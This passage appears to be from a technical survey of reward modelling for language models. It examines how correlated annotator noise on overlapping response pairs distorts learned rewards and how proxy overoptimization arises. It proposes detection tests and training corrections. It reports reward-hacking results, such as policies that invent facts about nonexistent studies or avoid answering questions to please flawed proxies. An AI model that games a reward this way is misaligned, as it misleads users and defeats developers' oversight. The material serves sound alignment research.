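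The proof requires data on every pair of responses, which most reward-modelling datasets lack. It also assumes that any annotator's rewards for two responses differ by at most a constant times the distance between the responses' embeddings. Inserting "not" into a medical instruction could reverse its value while barely changing its embedding, so the constant might have to be very large, and the guarantee would then cover only extremely close copies.

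A further assumption, that each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model, matters more for overlapping responses. It implies that as a copy approaches the original, the reward gap shrinks to zero and the choice between them approaches a coin flip. With correlated noise, judges may still agree almost unanimously, as they do about the bicycle with the bell. This inflates the gap, and the weights don't correct it. If A and A′ each have a weight of 1/4 and B has 1/2, the comparison of A′ with A counts half as much as each of the other two. With a negligible penalty on large scores, B's false lead over A then falls from 0.50 to 0.35.

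## What the distortion does under optimization

Optimizing a policy against a learned reward usually raises true quality at first. Overoptimization begins when true quality starts to fall. Inflated score gaps between overlapping responses can make this decline start earlier, but they cannot cause it on their own. Some ways of using the scores cancel part of the distortion.

### Measured overoptimization curves

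The classic measurements are from 2022. Judging true quality with people would have taken too many judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in their place. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

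gain = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

gain = d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n means sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The constant b measures how quickly the benefit wears off, and it was smaller for larger proxies. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 10 nats for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that the second formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

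Recent results are less uniform. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps of reinforcement learning and measured proxy and gold reward in standard deviations. By the end, 41 to 66 percent of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. In one run this share grew from 7 percent at step 50 to 39 percent at step 600. But gold reward levelled off and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty, since gold reward fell further in a run with a much weaker penalty.

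*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on prompts from a different source than their training data. For one existing method, the gold score rose under reinforcement learning but fell under best-of-n as n grew to 405. For another, which separates length from quality, the score fell under reinforcement learning and rose modestly under best-of-n. The change in gold score under one optimizer therefore does not reliably predict the change under another.

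The gold scores in these studies come from other models. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) instead used five tasks with checkable answers, and applied 13 learned reward models to 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions were all on a programming task. With one of the reward models in those exceptions, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by best-of-32. With three others, choosing by reward was worse than choosing at random, with losses reaching 8 to 17 points.

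### A stretched reward weakens the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning often maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The ideal solution gives each response a probability proportional to

(its starting probability) × exp(r / β).

If every reward is c times too large, the exponent becomes c·r/β. The policy then moves exactly as far as it would with correct rewards and a penalty of β/c. This happens when all pairs have the same noise correlation, the case Mosteller showed to be harmless for ranking.

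A small model gives a sense of the damage. Suppose that each response has two features, x1 and x2, whose amounts under the starting policy are independent standard normal variables. The true value of a response is

x1 − x1²/4 + x2.

The first feature helps up to an amount of 2 and then starts to hurt, as extra detail might, while the second always helps. Suppose the learned reward is x1 + x2, which has the right relative weights but misses the curvature. Multiplying a normal density by the exponential of a linear reward shifts its mean without changing its spread, so the optimized policy has a mean of t = 1/β on both features. Its KL divergence from the original policy is half the squared distance between their means, or t². The gain in average true value is 2t − t²/4, which peaks at 4.0 when β is 0.25 and the KL divergence is 16 nats.

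If every pair has a noise correlation of 0.75, all the rewards double. A developer who keeps β at 0.25 then gets a policy that has a mean of 8 on both features, is 64 nats from the starting policy, and produces a gain of zero.

A uniform stretch of the reward is simple to correct, because it doesn't change the curve relating the gain in human ratings to KL divergence. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) proves that for a small KL divergence K, this gain is approximately A√K + BK, where neither A nor B depends on the scale of the reward. A developer who stops at a chosen KL divergence therefore gets the same policy whatever the stretch. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, and that the KL penalty acted like early stopping, though they warn that this may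 be sensitive to training settings. Many developers also adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, which cancels the stretch automatically. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that others have dropped the penalty altogether, and describes KL control as a hedge that limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't repair the reward.

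A stretch that varies between prompts is harder to undo. Suppose the training pairs for one kind of prompt overlap heavily, with a correlation of 0.96, and those for another, equally common kind don't overlap at all. Rewards for the first kind are then five times too large. In the normal model the KL divergence grows with the square of the reward, so a single β produces 25 times as much divergence on the first kind as on the second. If the average divergence is 2 nats, the first kind has 3.85 nats and the second has 0.15. Suppose also that the true value on each prompt is x − x²/4, where x is how far the policy moves along a single feature. A divergence of 2 nats on every prompt would give the maximum gain of 1.0, while the uneven split gives an average of 0.66 because the policy moves past the optimum on the stretched prompts and stops well short of it on the others.

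Neither kind of stretch affects best-of-n, because it uses only the order of the scores within a prompt. Wrong relative weights change that order, so they do affect it.

| Error in the learned reward | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning with fixed β | Reinforcement learning stopped at a chosen average KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same stretch everywhere | No effect | Policy moves too far | No effect |
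| Stretch varies by prompt | No effect | Policy moves too far on stretched prompts | Movement is uneven across prompts |
| Wrong relative weights | Wrong responses win | Policy moves in the wrong direction | Policy moves in the wrong direction |

### Wrong weights in the two-feature model

Suppose developers teach the first feature through small edits with a noise correlation of 0.96, and the second through pairs with independent noise. Case V then gives the first feature five times the weight of the second, as in the earlier example of accuracy and helpful examples. The learned reward is 5·x1 + x2, even though an extra unit of either feature is worth about the same near the starting policy.

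Optimization now shifts the means to 5t and t. The KL divergence is (25t² + t²)/2 = 13t², and the gain in true value is

5t − (5t)²/4 + t = 6t − 6.25t².

This peaks at t = 0.48, with a gain of 1.44 at 3.0 nats. The correct weights reached a gain of 4.0 at 16 nats, so the distortion removes almost two thirds of the achievable gain and shrinks the safe range of optimization to less than a fifth of its size. The last two columns of the table show the results if the true value is x1 + x2, without the curvature.

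| KL divergence (nats) | Curved value, weights (1, 1) | Curved value, weights (5, 1) | Linear value, weights (1, 1) | Linear value, weights (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.18 | 2.00 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.44 | 3.46 | 2.88 |
| 8 | 3.66 | 0.86 | 5.66 | 4.71 |
| 12 | 3.93 | 0.00 | 6.93 | 5.76 |
| 16 | 4.00 | −1.04 | 8.00 | 6.66 |

With the curved value, the gain has the form d(a − bd), which Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n. It is d(2 − 0.25d) with the correct weights and d(1.66 − 0.48d) with the distorted weights, so the distortion lowers the initial slope a by 17 percent and nearly doubles b.

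With the linear value, the policy trained on distorted weights gains 17 percent less at every KL divergence, or needs 44 percent more divergence for the same gain, but its true value never declines as optimization continues. Larger inflation factors don't cause a decline either. Even if the reward ignored the second feature completely, the policy would lose only 29 percent of the gain, because moving along the first feature alone still raises the true value.

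Inflated weights produce overoptimization only if true value levels off or falls in the direction in which the policy moves too far. Here it falls because too much of the first feature is harmful. With the correct weights, true value also falls after 16 nats, because the learned reward misses the curvature in either case. The distortion makes the peak in true value lower and earlier.

The effect also depends on which feature is harmful in excess. If it were the second feature instead, so that the true value was x1 + x2 − x2²/4, the distorted weights would gain 6.35 at 16 nats and the correct ones only 4.0. Overweighting a feature that is always beneficial keeps the policy from overdoing the other one. Small edits often teach factual accuracy, and it is hard to see how a response could be too accurate. But a policy can easily add too many caveats, and if developers taught caveats through small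 edits, the version of the example in which the distortion does harm would apply.

All of these figures are derived from a model with two normally distributed features. Real policies change along many features during optimization, and nobody knows how much of each feature's weight comes from overlapping pairs.

### When shared errors help

The correlations discussed so far are between judges' errors, which distort the scores during training. A trained reward model also makes its own errors when it scores new responses. If these errors are similar across all the candidates for one prompt, they cancel when a developer picks the best candidate.

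Suppose that the candidates' true values are independent normal variables with a variance of 1, and that the reward is the true value plus an error, also with a variance of 1. The errors of any two candidates have a correlation of ρ. We can split each error into a part common to all the candidates, with variance ρ, and an individual part, with variance 1 − ρ. The common part raises every score equally and cannot affect which candidate wins. Selection therefore works as if the error variance were only 1 − ρ, and the average true value of the pick is

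(average of the largest of n standard normal draws) / √(2 − ρ).

For n = 16, the numerator is 1.77. The chosen candidate's true value is 1.25 when the errors are independent, 1.58 when their correlation is 0.75, and 1.77 when they are identical. When the errors are identical, the reward model always picks the best candidate, however large the errors are.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a related result under weaker assumptions. They show that the average difference in quality between the best of K candidates and the highest-scoring one is at most 2√(2v·ln K), where v measures only the errors that vary between responses. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt doesn't affect the bound or the selection, but it makes the reward misleading in absolute terms, for instance if a developer uses it to decide whether any of the candidates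 is good enough.

The gain from 1.25 to 1.58 assumes that the candidates' true values remain independent as their errors become correlated. Overlap between candidates would usually make both their true values and their errors similar, since a shared opening paragraph contributes the same value and the same error to each candidate. If the true values also had a correlation of 0.75, the pick would be only 0.62 better than an average candidate, because the candidates would differ less in quality. Shared errors help most when the candidates differ substantially in quality but share whatever confuses the reward model, such as an unusual topic or a difficult prompt.

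### Limited data and heavy-tailed errors

Overoptimization has other possible causes, some with much more experimental support than overlap. The simplest is a shortage of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They measured the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with n up to 8,192.

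The peak gain grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 99.0 percent for ln M and 80 percent for √M. The first two fits are too close to settle the exact shape, but the growth is clearly slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40 percent.

Their theory explains why. Suppose that the true values of responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than to pick the best of those 2M. A separate argument limits what a policy can gain within a KL divergence of K. Together they give

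gain ≤ σ√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt. Optimizing much beyond ln(pM) nats therefore brings little further benefit and risks exploiting errors. Wang and colleagues' results agree on the importance of data. At best-of-64, the share of proxy gain without matching gold gain fell from 42 to 17 percent as the training set grew from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs.

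More data of the same kind would not remove the distortion from overlap. But overlap makes limited data less of a problem in one respect, because when noise cancels, each label more reliably indicates which response is better.

Another candidate is heavy-tailed error, where extreme values are much more common than in a normal or exponential distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can then fail completely, so that a policy earns an enormous reward while remaining almost identical to the starting policy and no better in true quality. For example, suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds x is 1/x³, so that one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. Raising that rate to one in a thousand increases the average reward by at least 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats from the starting policy. With normal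 errors of variance 1, the same gain would require 0.5 nats.

Best-of-n is less vulnerable because it cannot concentrate on extreme responses that never appear among the n samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows this advantage for a broad class of reward distributions. Best-of-n can still lose its benefit as n grows. Gui and colleagues prove that if the true value is bounded and the error is independent of it, the outcome for very large n depends on the tail of the error. The true value of the selected response approaches the best possible value with normal errors, levels off below that with Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, and returns to the starting policy's average with heavy-tailed errors.

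Open reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues found that the rewards one such model gave to 16,000 texts sampled from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards and found none that would let a policy gain much reward at a low KL divergence. They conclude that the downturn in Gao and colleagues' experiments probably occurs because errors and true value are not independent, rather than because of heavy tails. The two-feature model fits this description. All its variables are normally distributed, and the policy fails because the responses that the reward overrates most are the ones with a harmful amount of x1.

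In principle, overlap could create a heavy tail. If 1 − ρ were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across pairs, the inflation factor 1/√(1 − ρ) would exceed any value f with probability 1/f², so one pair in a hundred would have a gap more than ten times too large. But pair-specific error caps the factor, and a network fitting many pairs at once would smooth out isolated extremes.

Even normal errors can cause a downturn if bad responses have more variable scores than good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct answers with a higher average reward and wrong answers with a larger spread. Best-of-n first improves and then deteriorates, as the luckiest wrong answers overtake the luckiest correct ones at around

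n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If the means differ by 1, this is about 7 samples when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. Distorted weights could also widen the difference in spread if wrong answers vary more than correct ones in an overweighted feature.

### Spurious features and errors that ensembles share

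A reward model may also reward features that have little to do with quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. The least acceptable one appears only 2 percent of the time under the starting policy, but a spurious component of the reward gives it the highest score. The reward still ranks the two common responses correctly, so it looks informative until optimization makes the rare response common.

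Reward errors harm the policy most when they affect the best responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared a simulated reward that reverses the order of the best responses with one that reverses the order of the worst. When the errors were among the best responses, the policy's win rate looked acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapsed as the divergence grew.

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that relative weights steer a policy. They trained two proxies, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, on comparisons from the same pool and matched them at 79.8 percent accuracy. Neither proxy could distinguish true statements from false ones. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97 to 100 percent of tests. Policies trained against the Llama proxy, which gave higher scores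 to a show of diligence, left 67 to 98 percent of plain factual questions unanswered and typically explained instead how to look up the answer. Formatting accounted for 35 percent of the unmatched proxy gain in one pairing of policy and proxy, and for at most 4 percent in either pairing with the Llama proxy.

These weights are wrong in the sense of the two-feature model, and they pushed policies in nearly opposite directions even though the proxies were equally accurate. They probably came from the proxies' pretraining, since the pool of comparisons was the same. Differences this large would make it hard to recognize weights inflated by overlap.

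Averaging several reward models removes errors that are specific to one of them. If J models have errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two models on the same response have a correlation of q, the variance of the average error is

σ²(1 + (J − 1)q) / J.

With five independent models, the variance falls to 0.2σ², and the true value of the best of 16 candidates rises from 1.25 to 1.61 in the model above. If q is 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6σ² and the true value rises only to 1.40. Averaging therefore helps less when the models' errors on the same response are correlated. This differs from correlation between candidates' errors under one model, which improves the selection.

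In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed. The models were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But on two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs reduced overoptimization more than ensembles of models from different fine-tuning runs, and both did better than single models. Some failures, such as the overuse of formulaic answer formats, remained in every ensemble because all the members had the same bias.

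Distortion from overlap should be an error of this shared kind. If every member learns from the same edited pairs with the same loss, every member will overweight the same feature. Averaging their scores will then preserve the mistake, and disagreement between them will not reveal it. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error common to all the models, because the scores would be the same if the error were part of true quality.

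### Evidence that would single out overlap

None of these experiments isolates overlap as a cause, and several show that overoptimization can occur without it. Gao and colleagues took their labels directly from the gold scores, without any judging noise, so unequal correlations in that noise cannot explain the downturn they observed. Aouad and colleagues also used noiseless labels in their main experiments. The slow growth with the number of comparisons remained when they added noise from the Bradley-Terry model, which makes every comparison equally noisy.

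Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their tasks, so overlap may have affected their reward models. But they did not compare pairs with different amounts of overlap.

The programming failures that Gui and colleagues found may not result from correlated noise. Seven of the 13 reward models had no such failure on the same task, and Gui and colleagues do not identify what distinguishes them. Differences in training data or in the ability to check code would explain this pattern at least as well as the similarity between correct and faulty programs, which may differ by a single bug.

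A convincing experiment would vary the correlation and hold everything else fixed. Researchers could simulate judges by adding noise of equal variance to every response's gold score. In one condition, the noise in a pair would become more correlated as the texts became more similar. In the other, it would always be independent. They would train a proxy on each set of labels, optimize a policy against each proxy, and compare the policies' gold scores at equal KL divergence. They would also need to match the proxies for accuracy, because correlated noise produces more reliable labels. The two-feature model predicts that the gold score will peak earlier and lower in the correlated condition only if the edited features are ones that a policy can overdo.

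The gold score in such an experiment must not depend on comparisons with the same flaw. In most overoptimization studies, the gold models are reward models, which usually learn from pairwise preferences. If overlapping pairs inflated the weights on the same features in both the gold model and the proxy, a policy that overused those features would score well on both, and the measured gold score would keep rising while true quality fell.

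## Detecting and correcting the distortion

Simulated judges could show how much harm overlap does during optimization. But a developer with a real dataset first needs to know whether overlap distorts the rewards at all, and two tests on human labels would help determine this.

### Comparing slopes

The developer sets aside some labelled pairs before training, measures how much text the two responses in each pair share, and sorts the pairs into groups by overlap. For each group separately, the developer then fits

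P(A preferred to B) = logistic( slope × (r(A) − r(B)) ).

A slope of 1 means the reward gaps correctly predict the group's preference rates, while a slope of 2 means the log-odds are twice the reward gaps. If rewards were proportional to utilities, the slope would be inversely proportional to d, the noise of the difference. The ratio of the slopes for close and distant pairs would then measure how much noise cancels.

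| Account of the noise | Slope for close pairs relative to distant pairs | Shape of the curve for close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every pair | 1 | Same as for distant pairs |
| Shared noise cancels | About 1/√(1 − ρ), or 5 at a correlation of 0.96 | Same shape, but steeper |
| Shared noise cancels, pair-specific error remains | Above 1, but at most √(1 + 2σ²/ω²) | Same shape, but steeper |
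| Judges overlook edits and guess | Lower than cancellation alone would give, possibly below 1 | Levels off below 100 percent |
| One version is at least as good in every respect | Very high near a gap of zero | High even for the smallest gaps |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, warns that labels may become noisy and expensive if the compared responses are too similar. This could mean that judging similar responses is noisier, which would flatten the slope, or only that similar responses have small utility gaps, which lowers agreement without changing the slope.

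Equal accuracy in every group doesn't rule out distortion. Accuracy measures how often the judge chose the higher-scoring response, so multiplying every reward gap in one group by five would leave it unchanged. Agreement between judges can also stay the same, because overlap removes differences in value along with the noise. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the strength of preferences, uses a separate measure for the sizes of the gaps. On synthetic data, shuffling the sizes lowered this measure, while reversing only the signs left it at its best value.

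The result of the slope test depends on which pairs the reward model was trained on. In the earlier example, the model learned about accuracy from edited pairs and about helpful examples from independent pairs, and the fitted weights were 3.22 and 0.57. Those weights reproduce both preference rates, so both slopes are 1 and the test doesn't detect the distortion, even though the two features are equally valuable. If half of the accuracy pairs are edited and half are independent, the weight of accuracy is 1.39. The slope is then 2.3 for the edited pairs and 0.41 for the independent ones, which gives the correct ratio of 5.7. Training the reward model on independent pairs alone and testing it on both kinds would give the same ratio.

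The slope may also be steep because training stopped early. Xie and colleagues showed that a model trained with the usual loss learns slowly from pairs with similar representations, so its reward gaps for close pairs may still be too small. Random errors in the predicted gaps flatten the slope, especially where the true gaps are small.

The test needs a moderate number of labels. If every pair has a predicted gap of 0.57, a developer can easily detect a noise correlation of 0.96 with 500 labels per group. At a correlation of 0.5, the slope is only 1.4 times as steep, so the developer would miss the difference more often than not with 500 labels per group but would usually find it with 2,000.

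No 2025 or 2026 study of language-model data seems to have reported such slopes. Xie and colleagues came closest. They sorted benchmark pairs by the distance between the responses' representations and counted the pairs that only one of two models ranked correctly. NormBT's advantage over the usual loss was clearest among close pairs, but the slopes can't be calculated from these counts.

### Testing triples

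A second test needs no reward model. The developer takes a response A, an edited copy A′ and an unrelated response B, and has many judges compare each pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A′ over A must equal the log-odds of A′ over B plus those of B over A.

The test is simplest when judges split evenly between A and B. Any model with one score per response and constant noise then implies that A′ beats B as often as it beats A. With the earlier correlation of 0.96, A′ beats B 64 percent of the time and A 96 percent of the time. A hundred judgments of each pair would put this difference six standard errors from zero. With a correlation of 0.5, the rates are 64 and 69 percent, and the developer would need about 1,200 judgments of each pair to detect the difference. The judgments can come from many triples, but one set of judges should select the triples and another should provide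 the data. Otherwise some triples will qualify only because a small sample happened to split evenly.

Independent noise can also produce this violation if B is much harder to judge than A. Adding B′, an edited copy of B, removes this ambiguity. As with Tversky and Russo's rectangles, if the noise is independent, pairs that mix a version of A with a version of B cannot be noisier, on average, than both of the pairs that match a response with its own edited copy.

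Another copy of A with a different improvement can distinguish cancellation from dominance. Cancellation would also make the two improved copies easy to compare with each other, but dominance might not.

### Dividing the gap by a function of overlap

If the tests reveal cancellation, the most direct correction is to replace the training formula with

P(A preferred to B) = logistic( (r(A) − r(B)) / s(o) ), where s(o) = √(1 − κo).

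Here o is the measured overlap, from 0 to 1, and κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The formula follows from the earlier expression for d if the noise correlation equals the overlap. In that case κ is 2σ² / (2σ² + ω²), the share of the noise that can cancel. With κ at 0, the formula reduces to the usual one. With κ at 1 and an overlap of 0.96, the divisor is 0.2, and a preference rate of 96 percent gives a reward gap of 0.64 instead of 3.22. Two independent responses with the same utility gap would get a reward gap of 0.57. The small difference comes from fitting a logistic curve to normal noise.

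The developer needs the divisor only during training. Afterwards the reward model still gives each response a single score, which best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning can use as before.

NormBT also uses the distance between responses, but it scales the loss for each pair instead of the reward gap inside the formula. The gap that minimizes the loss for an isolated pair is therefore still 3.22, and training approaches it faster. NormBT does help models rank similar responses. In further tests by Xie and colleagues, accuracy rose from 57.9 to 59.0 percent on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle differences, and from 30.1 to 34.2 percent on RewardBench-2, but these accuracies do not measure the sizes of the gaps.

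Letting a network learn a separate divisor for every pair would not work, because the data would not determine how far apart the responses' scores should be. A 96 percent preference fits a score gap of 3.22 with a divisor of 1, a gap of 0.57 with a divisor of 0.18, and any other positive gap with a suitable divisor. Any set of scores that orders each pair correctly can therefore fit the data perfectly.

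Using a single function of overlap for the whole dataset is more restrictive, but the data may still not determine every weight. Suppose that accuracy varies only in edited pairs, helpful examples vary only in independent pairs, and the divisor for independent pairs is 1. The data then determine the weight of helpful examples, but only the ratio of accuracy's weight to s(o). An accuracy weight of 3.22 with no correction fits exactly as well as a weight of 0.57 with a strong correction.

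If accuracy also varies in some independent pairs, the developer can use those pairs to find accuracy's weight, 0.57, and then use the edited pairs to find their divisor, 0.18. The developer could apply this divisor to other features that vary only through edits, but that assumes equal overlap cancels the same fraction of noise for every feature, which is doubtful for changes of layout. A correction learned from factual edits would shrink the weight of numbered lists too much.

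The closest tested method learns a divisor for each prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) combines this divisor with margins, which are target reward gaps based on how strongly the annotator preferred a response. The paper proves that known margins can determine a prompt's divisor only if they don't add up like differences between scores. For example, margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C add up, so they don't determine the divisor. If the margin for A over C is 1 instead, they no longer add up and do determine the divisor. The theorem assumes the model's exact comparison scores are known, but real data contain only choices and ratings of preference strength.

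The divisor cannot be estimated from a single pair, and most of the training prompts had only one, so Khorasani and colleagues predicted it from features of the prompt and kept it between 0.5 and 2. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model to judge responses to 800 test prompts. The policy with learned divisors beat ordinary DPO on 65.3 percent of prompts, while a policy with a constant divisor beat it on 56.6 percent. The learned-divisor policy beat the constant-divisor policy on 57.7 percent.

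This is evidence that a variable divisor can improve a policy, but the divisor may not measure noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove that their procedure can assign a larger divisor to a prompt just because its responses vary more in length, and they normalize for length to avoid this. Every pair of responses to a prompt also gets the same divisor, so it cannot correct close pairs relative to distant ones. Khorasani and colleagues did not examine overlap.

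### Covariance based on similarity

Thurstone's full model can use text similarity to predict the whole noise covariance matrix. The developer chooses a similarity function k(A, B) that equals 1 for identical texts and falls as they diverge, such as a bell curve of the distance between embeddings. The preference rate is then

Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / d ), where d² = 2σ²(1 − k(A, B)) + ω².

This model also predicts choices among three or more responses, which a separate divisor for each pair does not. Rankings could therefore help estimate it, along with pairwise comparisons.

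Gaussian-process preference models also use the similarity between items, but to estimate utilities rather than to adjust the noise. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, here over possible utility functions. In the standard version, the analyst assumes in advance that similar items probably have similar utilities. *LILO* (2025) fits this version to pairwise labels that a language model derives from written feedback. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) applies the same idea to choosing a language model for a user. Its formula still divides every utility gap by √2 σ, so the noise is the same however similar the two items are.

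That assumption reduces inflated gaps at first, but its influence fades as judgments accumulate. Suppose the analyst starts with a variance of 1 for each utility and a correlation of 0.96 between the utilities of A and A′. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 96 percent of judgments favour A′. After 17 judgments, the most probable gap is 0.5, which happens to be correct. After about 136 judgments it is 1.5, and it continues to rise towards 2.5, the inflated value that Case V gives. The analyst therefore has to include the similarity between A and A′ in the model of the noise as well.

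In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), people compared vibration patterns and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and a Gaussian-process model assumed more noise when confidence was lower. Text annotators could easily provide such ratings. But people may be confident either because a comparison is easy or because one response is much better. In the second case, a correction based on confidence would wrongly shrink the gap between the responses.

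No study has yet tested noise covariance based on text similarity on language-model data. The closest are the film experiments by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, in which some models represented each film by a language-model embedding. Correlated probit never beat logit with those embeddings. Ameli and colleagues used human votes on chatbot responses, but their covariances describe whole chatbots, so d is the same for any two responses from a given pair of chatbots, however much text the responses share.

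### Reward models that output a distribution

Several recent reward models predict a range of possible scores for each response. In the Gaussian version, the network outputs a mean r and a standard deviation s, and the preference rate is

Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ).

This is Thurstone's Case III, which lets the noise variance differ between responses but assumes no correlation. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also gives each response a Gaussian reward and trains on ordinary preference pairs. It applies the logistic function to the difference between the two rewards, so more variance can only move a predicted preference closer to one half.

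Ignoring the correlation can make the fitted variances misleading. For A, A′ and B, the Gaussian formula reproduces all three preference rates with the correct means if the variances are 0.04 for A and A′ and 1.96 for B. The true variance of each response is 1. B's fitted variance is higher only because B has no edited copy in the data. If the dataset also contains B′, an edited copy of B, no set of variances fits every pair with the correct means.

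This error matters if a developer penalizes uncertain responses. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that choosing responses by a low quantile of the predicted reward improved best-of-n selection. In the example, B's predicted standard deviation is seven times A's, so this rule would rank B below A even though they are equally good and equally noisy.

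Fang and colleagues also address the problem that comparisons alone do not determine the scale. They add two labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If z1 and z2 are the normal deviates of the two rates, and τ1 and τ2 are the thresholds, then

s = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2) and r = τ1 + s·z1.

For instance, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, a response that exceeds 0 in 84 percent of judgments and 1 in 50 percent has a mean and standard deviation that are both about 1.

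Trained on 8,000 comparisons, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model reached 71.7 percent accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 73.2 percent for the Gaussian model without thresholds and 82.1 percent for the best model with thresholds. One version with thresholds scored 80.4 percent on RewardBench but 58.2 percent on PPE-P, below Bradley-Terry's 59.3 percent. The threshold labels came from an existing reward model or from language-model judges, so some of the improvement may come from information about quality in those labels instead of better estimates of noise. The Gaussian model without thresholds deteriorated quickly under reinforcement learning.

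Threshold labels could also reveal the correlation that the Gaussian formula leaves out. They determine the utilities and standard deviations without any comparisons, so a pair's preference rate can then be used to calculate d, and from that ρ. If the labels show that A′ is 0.5 better than A and both have a standard deviation of 1, a preference rate of 96 percent implies a correlation of about 0.96. Fang and colleagues assume independence within each pair, so their training would have to compromise between the two kinds of label. Letting ρ depend on overlap would be a small change to their model, but the threshold labels would have to reflect the same human noise as the comparisons.

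Other distributional models share the independence assumption or do not model the pair. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale and treats the ratings of the two responses as independent. The model therefore cannot assign a near-certain preference between two versions of an answer that have the same wide spread of ratings, so training has to separate their distributions. The method improved accuracy by 2.9 to 7.4 percent over earlier reward models. Adding labels of good, normal or bad changed the average over four benchmarks by less than one point.

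*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) adds a distribution to a reward model after its training. This method raised the average win rate on one benchmark from 42.7 to 46.0 percent. It learns from the original model's scores, so it would probably inherit any inflated gaps between them. It also discards the roughly 25 percent of pairs that the model ranks wrongly, which could remove many of the close pairs that are difficult for such models. None of these studies reports results at different levels of overlap.

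### Choosing what to compare

Banning edited pairs would avoid much of the distortion but waste valuable data. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a utility gap of 0.5 σ with a standard error of 0.1 σ. If d is known, this takes about 330 comparisons of independent responses, but only about 42 comparisons of an edited pair with a noise correlation of 0.96, because each label is much more reliable.

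Edits also separate features that usually occur together. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers two features, such as truthfulness and following instructions. When the differences in the two features have a correlation of 0.9, each response is better on one feature in only 14 percent of pairs, compared with half of pairs when the differences are uncorrelated. These conflicts reveal the features' relative weights, and developers can create them by editing responses.

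For example, a developer can correct an error in one copy of a response and add a helpful example to another. If the noise is symmetric and judges split evenly, the two improvements are equally valuable, however much of the noise cancels. By adjusting one improvement until judges split evenly, the developer could measure relative values without knowing d. This would directly reveal the error in a model that gives accuracy 5.7 times the weight of an example. This method takes more writing than making a single correction, and each trade-off needs many judgments.

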